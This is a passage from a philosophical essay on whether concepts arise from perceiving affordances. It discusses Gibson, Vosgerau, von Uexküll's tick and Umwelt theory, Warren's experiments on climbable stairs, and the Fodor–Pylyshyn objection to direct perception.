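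People also disagree about whether an affordance has to be perceptible. On the 2026 reading it does, so a change in friction underfoot that gives no advance sign is not an affordance, however much it matters to someone walking. A commenter replies that some affordances come with information about them and others don't. How much information light carries about affordances is an empirical question, but an animal can hardly form a concept of something that never makes a detectable difference to it.

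### Is perceiving an affordance a way of classifying?

Gibson denied that perceiving an affordance means classifying an object. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or part of a wall, and these uses don't exclude one another. People who know what they can do with the stone can call it whatever they like. Gibson thought this view freed psychology from assuming that the world comes in fixed classes, each with its own defining features and name. Turvey and colleagues similarly point out that "shoe" names an object with many affordances, not a single affordance. A person might wear a shoe, throw it or prop a door open with it.

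This is a good argument against treating affordances as a system of exclusive labels, but a much weaker one against the claim that an animal that perceives affordances groups things together. A person who sits on stools, ledges and tree stumps treats them as equivalent for sitting, and so has a concept in the minimal sense of a summary. The same object can fall under any number of such summaries.

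Turvey and colleagues give an example of a useful grouping from certain South African limpets, which have two predators, a starfish and a smaller sea snail. Limpets above a certain size attack the snail but flee from the starfish, and even larger limpets attack both. The category "enemy I can attack" therefore matches no species and no property that physicists study, and it covers different animals for different limpets. Turvey and colleagues argue that its absence from physics and biology textbooks doesn't make it a mental construction. They regard it as a real property of limpets and predators taken together.

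They also describe how an animal might pick out a category like this. A marsh periwinkle, a small snail, climbs plant stems when the tide comes in. A scientist would explain why a stem is climbable by citing its rigidity and surface and the snail's weight and mucus, but the snail needs none of this information. Turvey and colleagues guess that it responds to any upright, opaque surface that is tall enough and takes up a suitable width of its view. In a salt marsh, things that look like this are reliably climbable. So even here, the snail uses the cue because it predicts what will happen if the snail climbs.

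Many philosophers set a stricter requirement for concepts. Gottfried Vosgerau, for example, requires that a thinker be able to combine a concept with representations of different objects to form thoughts, such as "that ledge is a seat". The periwinkle probably can't do this. But the way people perceive a postbox, as Gibson describes it, comes close to meeting the requirement. He says that people perceive what the box affords when they identify it "as such", and that they know its use even when it is out of sight. This is hard to distinguish from classifying something as a postbox. Gibson also says that children must learn what things afford other people, which requires them to think about actions they may be unable to perform.

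### From bumps and doorknobs to concepts

Vosgerau (2024), in *Ecological Empiricism*, tries to show how a child could get from affordances to concepts. Babies begin with unintended movements, some of them before birth. When an arm swings and hits something, the baby feels pressure. Through repetition, the baby learns which sensations go with which movements, and so learns what Vosgerau calls basic affordances, such as being touchable or soft. These are not yet concepts, because they represent the state of the baby more than any property of the object.

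Next, the baby connects basic affordances with what it can see. It finds that certain surfaces are soft when touched, and so learns how soft things look. Vosgerau objects to Gibson's claim that people perceive affordances directly, because appearances can mislead. A paper chair made to look like wood would look fit to sit on even though it isn't.

In the last step, abstraction, the child stops paying attention to its own movements and treats what remains as a property of the object. "Something I bump into" becomes "solid", "something I can walk on" becomes "path", and "something I can sit on" becomes "seat". Vosgerau only sketches the mechanism, borrowing from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. When a baby turns its head, the image of a teddy bear slides across its eye. Once the baby can predict the slide from the movement, it can ignore both and treat whatever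 is left as information about the bear.

Heras-Escribano, Travieso and Lobo (2024), in *An Affordance-Based Approach to the Origins of Concepts*, propose a way to explain the origins of concepts without mental representations. They give the example of a doorknob. After opening a few doors, a person expects a door to swing on a vertical hinge, although the knob's appearance doesn't show which way the door will turn. Repeated experience produces expectations, then tendencies to move in certain ways, and eventually habits. If a door tipped over like a drawbridge, the person would have to revise the habit. Heras-Escribano and colleagues use the term "embodied concept" for the set of consequences that someone has learned to expect from a kind of object or situation. They think that infants and some other animals have embodied concepts, and that these provide the material for ordinary concepts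 once there is language.

Both proposals rely on prediction. In Vosgerau's, the child must predict its sensations before it can separate the object from its own movements, and an embodied concept is a set of expectations. The baby and the person at the door predict what will happen to them next if they act, whereas Wentworth's agent predicts what is going on many steps away.

Neither proposal includes a direct test. Vosgerau leaves open how abstraction works in detail and how concepts built this way support reasoning. Heras-Escribano and colleagues say they are describing the steps that lead up to concepts, not giving a full account of them.

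### Prime numbers and galaxies

Seats and paths are easy cases because they have obvious uses. It is less clear what anyone does with a prime number, but a child could plausibly get a first idea of primes from handling small numbers of things. Twelve pebbles can form a rectangle of three rows of four, but thirteen can form only a single line. A child with thirteen sweets can't share them equally among any number of friends from two to twelve. Vosgerau counts numerical relations, such as one rod being twice as long as another, among the sources of affordances, and thinks they may give rise to some of the most reliable correlations in nature.

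But mathematicians also work with primes of more than a hundred digits, and the observable universe doesn't contain enough atoms to lay one out in pebbles. They use symbols instead. A person with a pencil can show that 97 is prime by checking that none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides it. Gibson noted that a pencil affords making marks, but this doesn't explain how the marks come to stand for numbers. Heras-Escribano and colleagues leave that step to language, so "prime number" is not a counterexample to their proposal.

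Vosgerau's account is meant to cover more concepts, and does so by broadening what can count as an action to include thinking, investigating and measuring. A temperature that someone can measure "affords being known", as when a cook reads an oven thermometer to learn whether the oven is ready for bread. No one can touch a galaxy, but astronomers can measure its light with a telescope, so Vosgerau could treat it in the same way.

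Any property that people can discover affords being known, so the requirement of a matching action no longer excludes much. Vosgerau wants to exclude artificial properties like Nelson Goodman's "grue", which Vosgerau describes as being green at one time and blue at a certain later time, because they don't correlate with anything people can do. Yet Vosgerau accepts "shimmering", which is being green from one angle and blue from another, because people can discover it by walking round the object. They could also wait and discover that an object was green in July and blue in October. Vosgerau can reply that no reliable pattern of this kind exists, which seems right. But then the lack of a reliable pattern excludes grue, and the requirement of a matching action contributes very little.

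Vosgerau uses reliability to measure how natural a property is. The stricter the correlation that reveals a property, the less the property depends on the mind that detects it. "Instrument for piercing" is more natural than "fork", because piercing depends on physics, while what counts as a fork depends partly on table manners. Metaphysically, the most natural properties are those that scientists can measure most consistently, such as temperature. Temperature is also one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, so the two accounts lead to some of the same concepts, even though Vosgerau's starts from a baby's flailing arms and theirs starts from information shared across a distance.

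They still disagree about concepts like "seat". Vosgerau holds that a concept built from an affordance keeps its link to the thinker's own actions, even when the thinker no longer notices it. We can test for this link by imagining the same object and a different body. If a person's legs were half as long, many seats would stop being seats, but thirteen would still be prime and the stars of the Andromeda galaxy would still be bound together by gravity. People learned about primes and galaxies through their actions, but those actions don't determine what counts as a prime or a galaxy. Astronomers have some choice about where to draw the line between the smallest galaxies and the largest star clusters, but that choice doesn't depend on their bodies.

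## Does each species live in a perceptual world of its own?

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), the Estonian-born biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) says that what an animal perceives and what it does together form a closed unit, its Umwelt. He asks readers to imagine a bubble around every animal in a meadow. Anyone who stepped into one would find that many features of the meadow had vanished and that the rest had new connections. He thinks astronomers live in such bubbles too. Although their telescopes reach the most distant stars, he calls everything they see there a tiny excerpt from nature, tailored to human capacities.

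### How a tick finds blood

Von Uexküll's best-known example is a female tick that has mated and needs blood before she lays her eggs. In his account she is blind and deaf, and her light-sensitive skin guides her to the tip of a twig, where she waits. All mammals give off butyric acid from glands in their skin, and when the tick smells it, she lets go. If she lands on something cold, she has missed the mammal and has to climb up again. If she lands on a mammal, she runs about in its hair until she finds a warm, bare patch, then bores in and drinks. Afterward she drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

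Von Uexküll describes each step as a loop, or functional cycle. A perception mark is a feature that sets off an action, such as the smell of the acid. An effect mark is what the action does to the object, such as the bump when the tick hits the mammal's hair. The effect mark then extinguishes the perception mark, so the feel of the hair replaces the smell and the tick starts to run about. Warmth then replaces the feel of the hair, and the tick starts to bore. Each loop passes through the mammal as well as the tick, because one step leads to the next only if the smell, the hair and the warm skin belong to the same animal.

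A mammal's body affects its surroundings in hundreds of ways, and this tick responds to three of them. She therefore registers a mammal as at most three yes-or-no answers, which are the same for a cow, a mouse and a person. Von Uexküll thought this helped her, because an animal with few cues acts more surely, and "certainty is more important than riches". But the cues help her only because they occur together with blood. The animals she treats as alike are roughly those that zoologists call mammals, so an Umwelt with so few cues can still contain a category that a very different mind would recognise.

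### What biologists now know about ticks

Biologists have since found that ticks use many more cues. *Synergistic attraction of Western black-legged ticks, Ixodes pacificus, to CO2* (2023) lists carbon dioxide, odours, body heat, infrared radiation and vibrations among the host cues that ticks detect while waiting on vegetation. These ticks then cling to a passing animal instead of dropping onto it. Other ticks hunt by crawling towards a host, and some species change strategy between life stages.

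Real ticks also tell hosts apart. According to *Similar Trajectories in Current Alcohol Consumption and Tick-Borne Diseases* (2021), general cues such as carbon dioxide alert a waiting tick that a host is near, and more specific cues, such as an individual's body odour, determine whether it stays on that host. Ticks also sense things other than hosts. They do much of their smelling with Haller's organ, a structure on the front legs found in no other animal. *Tick Haller's Organ, a New Paradigm for Arthropod Olfaction* (2017) reports that the organ also detects pheromones, chemicals that make ticks gather, and cues they need for life off the host.

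Umwelten differ even among tick species. In one experiment in *Behavior of Nymphs and Adults of the Black-Legged Tick Ixodes scapularis* (2022), ticks on a T-shaped track could walk towards a heating element at 32 °C. Lone star ticks, adults and young, preferred the warm side, while black-legged ticks showed no preference. In von Uexküll's story, warmth matters to the tick only after it has landed.

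Von Uexküll's emphasis on smell has lasted better. *Ticks home in on body heat* (2019) reports that ticks use several senses to find a host but that most researchers think smell matters most. *Current Knowledge on Chemosensory-Related Candidate Molecules Potentially Involved in Tick Olfaction* (2023) supports this and adds that ticks don't appear to have hearing organs. His claim that the tick has no sense of taste is more doubtful. He based it on experiments in which ticks bored through an artificial membrane and drank any liquid of the right temperature, but these show only that taste doesn't stop a tick from drinking. *Chemosensory and Behavioural Responses of Ixodes scapularis to Natural Products* (2020) describes small sense organs on the mouthparts that serve several functions, and distinguishes detecting chemicals by contact from smelling them.

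An example with invented numbers shows why a tick might use several cues. Suppose a host is within reach during one minute in a thousand, and a smell is present in 90 per cent of those minutes and 1 per cent of the others. When the tick notices the smell, the chance that a host is there is about 8 per cent. Suppose also that carbon dioxide is just as reliable, and that the two cues are independent given whether a host is there. When the tick notices both, the chance is about 89 per cent. The host's presence explains why the cues occur together, just as a coin's bend explains why its tosses tend to agree. The tick as now understood is therefore a better example for the prediction-based account than von Uexküll's tick was.

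Uexküll's hens are a worse problem for the view that concepts come from prediction. A hen that hears her chick peeping rushes towards it and pecks at an imaginary enemy. But if the chick is tied up under a glass bell, where she can see it struggle but can't hear it, she ignores it. Another hen had hatched one black chick among white ones. She ran to help when she heard it peep, then pecked at it when she saw it. Sight and sound both carry information about the same chick, so a mind that kept whatever best explained its observations would connect them. These hens didn't, but responding to the peep alone normally works, because a peeping chick usually does have an enemy nearby.

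### Functional tones and search images

The same object can also prompt different actions in the same animal. In von Uexküll's example of hermit crabs and a sea anemone, a crab that had a shell but had lost the anemones that protected it from squid planted the new one on its shell. A crab that had also lost its shell tried in vain to crawl inside the anemone. A crab that had both but had gone hungry for some time began to eat it. A thing's functional tone, or "effect tone" in the English translation, is the meaning it takes on from what the animal is about to do with it. Von Uexküll says the anemone had a protective tone in the first case, a dwelling tone in the second and a feeding tone in the third.

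Dogs and people give objects different tones. E. G. Sarris worked with a dog that had learned to jump onto a chair at the command "chair". When the chair was gone, the dog jumped onto boxes, shelves and overturned footstools at the same command, though no person would have sat on many of them. Von Uexküll concluded that an animal can distinguish as many objects as it can perform actions. In a furnished room, a person finds things for sitting, eating, reading and writing, while a fly treats almost everything except the lamp and the things on the table as a surface to run on. Von Uexküll's conclusion is too strong, at least for people, who can tell a blue cup from a green one even when they use both in the same way.

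A functional tone resembles an affordance, but it changes with the animal's mood and can be wrong. The anemone had a dwelling tone for the crab without a shell, although the crab couldn't live in it.

A tone can depend on mood without being private. Suppose an observer meets one of the three crabs, each equally likely. The observer starts with about 1.58 bits of uncertainty about what the crab will do with the anemone. Examining the anemone won't reduce this uncertainty, because all three crabs meet the same kind. Looking at the crab's back removes all of it, because one crab has a bare shell, one has no shell, and the hungry one has a shell with an anemone on it.

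Von Uexküll uses the term "search image" for the appearance that an animal expects of what it is looking for. While staying with a friend, he had got used to a clay water pitcher at his place at lunch. One day the butler broke it and put out a glass carafe instead. Von Uexküll looked for the pitcher and didn't see the carafe until his friend told him the water was in its usual place. He also repeats a report that a hungry toad that has just eaten an earthworm will snap at a matchstick, whereas one that has eaten a spider will snap at an ant or a bit of moss. He uses the term "search tone" for cases where an animal looks for anything that would serve a purpose, as people do when they want to sit down.

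These are anecdotes, though most people have overlooked something in plain view. Von Uexküll didn't see the carafe even though light from it reached his eyes. The toad's search image is also a kind of prediction, based on its last meal.

### One oak, many objects

Von Uexküll brings these ideas together in the example of an oak tree. An old forester choosing which trees to fell sees a few cords of wood and ignores a bulge in the bark that looks like a human face. A little girl sees the face and takes the whole tree for a dangerous demon. A fox has its den among the roots, which serve as a roof, and an owl shelters behind the branches. A bark beetle finds food under the bark and lays its eggs there. An ichneumon wasp drills through the wood with its egg-laying tube to reach the beetle's larvae and lays its eggs in them.

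Von Uexküll thought that adding up the properties the oak has for all these creatures would produce only chaos, since its wood is both hard and soft. But this isn't a contradiction, because the wood resists most animals and gives way to the wasp's drill, just as an adult can grasp a cube that a child can't.

The example runs together three claims:

- Selection: animals respond to different parts of one world.
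- Grouping: animals sort the same parts into different kinds.
- Separate worlds: there is no single world for animals to select from or sort.

The fox and the owl illustrate selection, because the roots that shelter the fox lie outside the owl's Umwelt. The flower stem in von Uexküll's 1940 essay *A Theory of Meaning* illustrates grouping. A girl picks the stem for a bouquet, an ant walks up it, a cicada larva taps it for liquid, and a cow eats it. Each classes the stem with different things, the girl with ribbons she could wear instead and the cow with hay it could eat instead.

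Neither example requires separate worlds, but von Uexküll believed in them. He calls an animal's Umwelt a piece cut out of the surroundings that we see around it, and he adds that these surroundings are "nothing else but our own, human environment", where "environment" is the translator's word for Umwelt. The meadow we see around the tick is therefore part of the human Umwelt, not a shared world from which the tick's Umwelt is selected. He says that "the belief in the existence of one and only one world" feeds the illusion that other creatures live in the same space and time as we do.

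Researchers in Rostock kept ticks alive for eighteen years without food. Jakob von Uexküll thinks no animal could endure an unchanging world for so long, so time must stand still for the tick until it smells butyric acid. He infers that there is no time without a living subject. He also cites an experiment by Ernst Heinrich Weber on the perception of space. Two compass points more than a centimetre apart feel separate on the nape of the neck, but they seem to draw together and merge as the experimenter moves them down the back without changing the gap.

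Both arguments depend on what he wants to deny. The researchers counted the tick's eighteen years on their own calendar, and Weber's result is surprising only because the points stay the same distance apart. The experiment shows that some patches of skin detect smaller distances than others, which is a matter of selection and grouping.

Von Uexküll, who saw himself as carrying on Immanuel Kant's philosophy, could reply that calendars and compasses belong to the human Umwelt and are not evidence of anything beyond it. He did believe in a Nature beyond it, which produces every Umwelt and which no one can ever know. But if people are shut inside their own Umwelt, it is hard to see how he could know so much about the tick's. Schnödl and Sprenger (2021) explain in *Uexküll's Surroundings* that if each Umwelt is a set of objects, an observer can compare two of them only with access to a larger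 set that contains both. They find support in his writings both for closed worlds and for such a common surrounding, and argue that he never reconciled the two.

### The plan behind the bubbles

If animals don't share a world, something has to explain why they fit together so well, as when a flower suits the bee that visits it. Von Uexküll rejected natural selection and appealed instead to a plan in nature. The later interface theory does rely on natural selection, since it says that evolution tunes perception to payoffs. As Klinke (2023) explains in *Arguing With Jakob von Uexküll’s Umwelten*, von Uexküll also thought that animals locked in their own worlds rarely compete for the same objects. His own example of the oak suggests otherwise, because woodpeckers and wasps both go after the beetle's larvae, and a larva that a woodpecker has eaten is no use to a wasp, however differently the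 two perceived it.

The plan gives every creature its proper place, and von Uexküll applied this to people. In the 1933 edition of his book on the state as an organism, he called on Hitler to fight the state's "parasites". Schnödl and Sprenger show that he used Umwelt theory to justify his antisemitism, claiming that Germany was the wrong place for the Umwelt of the Jews. In 1934 he sat on a Nazi committee for legal philosophy. Schnödl and Sprenger argue that his biology can't be separated from his politics. They make a good case about the plan and the closed worlds, which serve the same purpose in his biology and his politics. But one can accept that ticks respond to a limited set of cues without believing in the plan or in closed worlds.

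### Gibson's single environment

Gibson holds that each species has a niche, which he describes as a set of affordances, but not a world of its own. He writes that "there is only one environment, although it contains many observers", and that this environment would exist without the animals that need it to live. He warns against confusing the niche with the "phenomenal environment" that some animal psychologists describe, which people can mistake for a private world. He doesn't name von Uexküll there, though *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, the 1957 translation of von Uexküll's book, calls an Umwelt "the phenomenal world or the self-world of the animal".

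His account of hiding supports this. To hide is to go where others can't see you, so a child playing hide-and-seek has to consider what is visible from the seeker's position. That makes sense only if both children are moving among the same walls and furniture. Similarly, a log that existed only in a mouse's world would not protect it from an owl. A follower of Kant could answer that the log is still only an appearance, and the argument about hiding doesn't settle whether it is. But whether it is makes little difference to where concepts come from, as long as the mouse, the owl and a zoologist can all get information about the log.

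Some later psychologists want to keep the word Umwelt without giving up Gibson's realism. Feiten (2020), in *Mind After Uexküll*, describes how Baggs and Chemero use it to connect ecological psychology with the enactive approach, which holds that each organism brings forth its own world. *Scale Matters* (2020) uses their distinction between the physical world, the habitat and the Umwelt. On this view, the physical world exists at every scale, but an animal's environment is limited to the scale of its behaviour, which for humans runs from millimetres to kilometres. Fultot and Turvey (2019) think that von Uexküll's later theory of meaning had already moved towards Gibson's view and that it conflicts with his own concept of Umwelt.

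### What the claims imply for shared concepts

If animals differ only in which parts of the world they select, their concepts can still agree where those parts carry information about each other. A fox that knew only the roots of an oak and an owl that knew only its branches could both tell roughly how old the tree was, since roots and branches both thicken with age.

Species can have the same information and still group things differently. In *A Theory of Meaning*, von Uexküll describes two long poles joined by a row of short ones. The object is a ladder if it leans against a wall, and the short poles must then be one step apart. If it is fixed along the ground, it is a fence, and their spacing hardly matters. A climber and a farmer could both measure the spacing, but only the climber's summary has to include it. As with the eight step heights, the information alone doesn't favour either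 grouping.

Separate worlds would be a much more serious problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis than selection or grouping. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee requires Alice and Bob to observe the same two things and assign them the same probabilities. If the tick's smell and the zoologist's butyric acid belonged to no common world, there would be no probability of their occurring together. The mutual information between them would then be undefined, and we couldn't even ask whether the two minds had converged. Selection and grouping don't cause this problem, because different animals still keep parts of the same body of information. Von Uexküll's experiments also rely on shared information. Anyone who takes away a hermit crab's shell and correctly predicts what it will do with an anemone is using information that the crab's world shares with the human one.

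## Can light carry information about what a thing affords?

Someone looking at a staircase from across a hall has only the light that reflects off the steps into their eyes. The steps, the light and the eye form a Markov chain, so by the data processing inequality, looking can't give the person any information about the steps that wasn't already in the light. Gibson's theory is therefore partly about the information that light carries. If people can see that steps are climbable before they reach them, something in the light has to correspond to being climbable.

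Gibson thought the central question about affordances was whether ambient light contains the information needed to perceive them, rather than whether they are real. Ambient light is the light that reaches a place from all directions after reflecting off the surrounding surfaces. For his theory to work, this light must do more than reduce an observer's uncertainty a little. Dark clouds are some evidence of rain, but they often pass without any. Ecological psychologists say that a pattern in light specifies a fact about the environment when laws of nature guarantee that the two correspond, so that an observer who detects the pattern has no uncertainty left about the fact.

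Gibson imagined a sceptic who grants that light can specify a thing's shape, colour and texture but denies that it can specify whether the thing is good to eat. He answered that an affordance is a combination of surface properties. If light specifies each property, it also specifies the combination, and a visual system that can detect simple patterns might detect compound ones too. A climbable step, for instance, is a flat, rigid surface at a suitable height for the climber's legs, and height is the easiest of these properties to test.

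### Stairs measured in legs

The psychologist William Warren reported three experiments on stairs in *Perceiving affordances* (1984). In one, short men and tall men looked at life-size slides of staircases with risers (the vertical parts of the steps) of different heights, and judged whether they could climb each staircase without using their hands or knees. The tall men accepted higher risers than the short men did. But when Warren divided riser height by leg length, the boundary between "climbable" and "unclimbable" was nearly the same for both groups, at about 0.88. At that ratio, the boundary would be 66 centimetres for someone with 75-centimetre legs and 79 centimetres for someone with 90-centimetre legs. Warren calculated leg length by subtracting sitting height from standing height (Thompson 1999, *Climbability*).

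Warren also had a mechanical explanation for the number. To reach a very high step, a climber stands on one leg and folds the other thigh up against the body. The knee is then above the hip by the length of the thigh, and the lower leg hangs down from it. The highest step that the foot can reach is

*R* = *L* + *L*₁ − *L*₂

where *L* is the length of the whole leg, *L*₁ that of the thigh, and *L*₂ that of the lower leg down to the sole. If an 80-centimetre leg consists of a 35-centimetre thigh and a 45-centimetre lower leg, *R* is 70 centimetres, or about 0.88 of the leg. Anyone who wants to get up a higher step has to climb in some other way.

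The other two experiments were about comfortable steps. Warren measured how much energy people used on a moving staircase with adjustable risers. They used the least energy to climb a given height when the risers were about 0.26 of leg length. When people chose between pictures of staircases, they preferred risers of about 0.25 of leg length. For 80-centimetre legs that is 20 centimetres, a little higher than an ordinary domestic step.

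Warren and Whang (1987) did the same kind of experiment with doorways. Both broad and narrow walkers turned their shoulders when an opening was less than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. A person with 40-centimetre shoulders would start turning at about 52 centimetres. Those shoulders would fit through a smaller gap, but people sway as they walk and like to leave a margin.

Malo and Prié, in *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances*, call this the classical approach to studying affordances. Its measurements are body-scaled, with leg length and shoulder width as units instead of centimetres. They complain that the approach, despite its successes, has hardly changed the theory. That seems fair for the theory of what affordances are. The experiments are more useful for studying what people can see, because a body-scaled boundary raises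 the problem of how people could see the height of a distant step in units of their own leg length.

### How the distance cancels out

A low step nearby and a high step further away can take up the same angle in a person's view, so the angle alone doesn't determine the height. The horizon helps because, on level ground, it lies at the height of the observer's eyes. If the horizon cuts a fence post halfway up, the post is twice the observer's eye height, whether it is near or far.

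Suppose someone whose eyes are 160 centimetres above the floor stands 300 centimetres from a step with a 70-centimetre riser. Their line of sight to the bottom of the riser falls by 160 centimetres over that distance, and their line of sight to the top edge falls by 90. If α and β are the angles of these two lines below the horizon,

tan α = 160/300 and tan β = 90/300

which makes α about 28 degrees and β about 17. The riser's share of the whole drop is then

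(tan α − tan β) / tan α = (160 − 90) / 160 = 70/160 ≈ 0.44

The distance of 300 centimetres cancels out. At 600 centimetres the angles shrink to about 15 and 8.5 degrees, but the ratio is still 70/160. Psychologists call the object's height divided by the person's eye height the horizon ratio. If the person's legs are half as long as their eye height, the riser is 2 × 70/160 = 0.875 of their leg length, which is just climbable by Warren's boundary. They don't need to know the step's distance or its height in centimetres.

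This only works if the observer and the object stand on the same level floor. Indoors there is usually no visible horizon, but the observer can still tell which direction is level from their sense of balance and the way the lines of the room converge.

Eye height is a reliable measure of an opening's width only if the observer and the opening share a floor. Warren and Whang used this to test whether people rely on eye height. Their participants looked through a peephole at an opening, and the experimenters raised the floor on the far side without telling them. If this lowers the eye's height above the visible floor from 160 to 140 centimetres, the ratio of a 50-centimetre opening to eye height rises from 0.31 to 0.36, so the opening should look wider to anyone who uses that ratio. Participants did accept narrower openings as passable when the floor was raised.

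Mark (1987) strapped 10-centimetre blocks to people's feet and asked them about seats and stairs. According to Thompson's summary, people judged a surface by its height relative to their eye height. The blocks make a good test because they raise the highest seat a person can use by about 10 centimetres but barely change the highest step the person can climb, since the foot that has to clear the step also has a block under it.

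Someone with a normal eye height of 160 centimetres might have limits of 80 centimetres for a seat and 70 for a step. The blocks raise their eye height to 170 centimetres and their seat limit to 90, but leave the step limit at 70. If they keep using the old ratios of limit to eye height, they will put the limits at 85 and about 74, too low for the seat and too high for the step. Mark's participants at first made errors in these directions. Their judgements of seats then improved during the session, although they had not practised sitting down in the blocks. They must have learned something about their altered bodies from standing and looking around.

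### What the ratio leaves out

The light from the stairs supplies only the riser's height as a fraction of eye height. To tell whether they can climb it, a person also needs the relation between their eye height and their leg length. Suppose two people both have eyes 160 centimetres above the floor, but the first has 76-centimetre legs and the second has 84-centimetre legs. If they take turns standing at the same spot, the same light reaches them from a 70-centimetre riser. The highest riser the first person can climb is about 67 centimetres, and the highest the second can climb is about 74, so only the second can climb this one.

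Gibson's answer to this was that information about the environment always comes with information about the observer's own body, including their legs and hands. People can see their legs when they look down, and feel them the rest of the time. That is enough for judging leg length, which changes slowly, but it is less clear that it is enough for judging the strength and flexibility that climbing also requires. Warren's formula assumes a hip that bends all the way and a leg strong enough to lift the body from there. According to Thompson, Konczak and colleagues (1992) found that older adults judged whether they could climb a step partly by its height relative to their bodies and partly by how strong and flexible they thought they were. The figure of 0.88 applies to healthy young adults. The doorway ratio also varies with age, and older people start to turn their shoulders when a doorway is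 about 1.6 times as wide as their shoulders.

How steep a slope an infant can manage also depends on walking experience, which nothing about the slope reveals. Franchak and Adolph combined data from six studies in which 178 infants between 10 and 18 months old walked down slopes. Age accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in how steep a slope an infant could manage, and walking experience for 60 per cent.

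Franchak and Adolph also object to the idea of a sharp boundary. In their doorway experiment, the narrow-shouldered woman's success rate rose from about 2 to 98 per cent as the doorway widened by roughly three centimetres, and the broad-shouldered man's did so over roughly six. To reduce curves like these to a single number, some researchers take the most extreme opening or step that a person ever managed, and others take the point at which people succeed half, two thirds or three quarters of the time. If two people are equally good on average, the less consistent one will look better by the first method, because their best attempt is further from their average.

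So a perceiver needs to estimate the chance of success. This makes little difference for most stairs, since people rarely face a riser within a few centimetres of their limit, but it matters more for someone stepping over a stream.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

People's judgements can match their abilities without being direct in Gibson's sense, which would require seeing what a thing affords without inferring it from anything else. In *How direct is visual perception?* (1981), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argue that people can't do this. They begin with the worry that Gibson's claim is empty. Their example is the art historian Bernard Berenson, who could tell genuine Leonardos from fakes by looking at them. One could "explain" this by saying that all genuine Leonardos share the property of having been painted by Leonardo, and that Berenson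 picked up that property. But one could say the same sort of thing about anything anyone can recognise, so it explains nothing.

To avoid this, Gibson needs some limit on the properties that people can pick up. Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest limiting them to properties that figure in scientific laws about light. The texture of a surface qualifies, because there are laws about how textures reflect light. Edibility doesn't qualify, because being edible doesn't make a cucumber, an oyster and a loaf of bread reflect light in some common way. Edible things often have a characteristic colour or shape, and laws do connect colours and shapes with light. But the perceiver then has to get from the colour and shape to the edibility, and according to Fodor and Pylyshyn, the only method anyone has proposed is inference.

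They have another argument that applies even to surfaces. Gibson's information is just correlation, which, like mutual information, is the same in both directions, so an experimenter has to separate the light from the steps to find out which one a person's visual system responds to. People see an object when a hologram provides the light without the object, but they see nothing when the object is there and the lamp is off. The eye therefore detects a property of the light, and the mind uses its knowledge of how light correlates with surfaces to infer what surfaces are there.

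A creature might also detect an informative pattern without knowing what it means. Fodor and Pylyshyn give the example of a bird that flies into a window. Gibson's followers say that the bird failed to pick up the information that specifies the window. But the same light might be enough for a person to perceive the window, because people know a lot more about windows. On this view, what an observer perceives depends on what the observer already knows as well as on the light.

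### The ecological reply

Turvey, Shaw, Reed and Mace replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper in *Ecological Laws of Perceiving and Acting*. They argue, in part, that Fodor and Pylyshyn have changed the subject, because the two want to explain how people come to believe that something is a shoe, whereas Gibson wanted to explain how animals adjust their actions to their surroundings. Someone writing at a desk, for example, keeps adjusting their back, head and arm to the chair and the paper, mostly without forming any belief about either.

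They also argue that inference alone can't explain how animals perceive what things afford. Before a snail can infer from a pattern of light that a stem is climbable, it needs the hypothesis that some things are climbable. If it got that hypothesis by an earlier inference, it needed the same idea for that inference too. They call this taking out a loan of intelligence that science can never repay. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that natural selection supplies the hypothesis, by favouring snails that treat certain shapes as climbable. But selection could presumably also give snails a response that requires no hypothesis, which seems simpler for a snail.

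The most important part of the reply concerns laws. Turvey and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. It is a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. Suppose that diamonds are also the only things people mine in kimberlite, a type of rock. Everything mined in kimberlite would then have that refractive index, but this would not be a law, even though it is about the same stones. Dretske concluded that a law connects properties and is not just a true statement about a collection of things. Turvey and colleagues think Fodor and Pylyshyn went wrong by looking for something common to the light from every member of a collection, such as everything edible.

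They look instead for a chain of two laws. For the marsh periwinkle, a snail, the first law connects a pattern in the light with an upright, opaque surface of a certain height and width. The second connects such a surface with the snail's being able to climb it. If both laws hold, the pattern specifies that the snail can climb the thing.

The first link is ordinary optics. The second is harder to defend, because the snail would slide off a greased metal rod that was just as tall and opaque as a plant stem. Turvey and colleagues can answer that salt marshes don't contain greased rods. They maintain that every law applies only where its conditions hold. The laws of electron orbits, for example, don't apply in the core of the sun, where atoms have lost their electrons.

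But this answer is a substantial concession. Within the marsh, a snail that detects the pattern has almost no uncertainty left about whether it can climb, but outside the marsh it may have plenty. The connection is reliable because of what happens to grow in the marsh, and we can specify where it holds only by referring to where the snail lives. The two sides could agree on all the facts about the stems and snails and still disagree about whether to call the connection a correlation, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would, or a law of a limited domain, as Turvey and colleagues do.

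They disagree about errors as well. Turvey and colleagues deny that perception is faulty when a straight stick half under water looks bent. Water bends the light, so the stick ought to look bent, and an observer who pulls it out will see it straighten. Favela likewise argues that illusions stop being a problem for direct perception once we consider how a creature goes on acting in its surroundings. This works well when the observer can check again, as with the stick, but less well for the bird, which may not get another look.

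A shark finds a flatfish buried in sand by detecting its weak electric field. It also attacks buried electrodes that produce a similar field. Fodor and Pylyshyn could treat the electrodes as the equivalent of a hologram, showing that the shark responds to the field and not to the food. For Turvey and colleagues, the field specifies food wherever sharks normally hunt. Both descriptions are accurate. How reliable connections like the one between field and food are, and what makes them reliable, matters more for the origin of concepts, and these differ a great deal from one affordance to another.

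### Fruit, glass and slippery floors

Gibson used fruit as his example of visible food value. He wrote that ripe fruits and berries are more nutritious and that the colour of their surface specifies ripeness, though he admitted that people often misjudge what is good to eat. "Specifies" is too strong for many fruits. If half the berries on a bush are ripe and colour is misleading one time in ten, a berry's colour is useful to a hungry animal but leaves almost half the uncertainty about its ripeness.

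Other cues can reduce the rest. A ripening fruit usually changes its colour, smell, softness and sweetness together, so an animal could learn about its ripeness from several of these separately. This makes ripeness a plausible approximate natural latent. Many plants depend on animals to spread their seeds, and a change of colour helps the animals find fruit at the right time. The difference between ripe and unripe fruit is therefore visible partly because animals have long eaten fruit.

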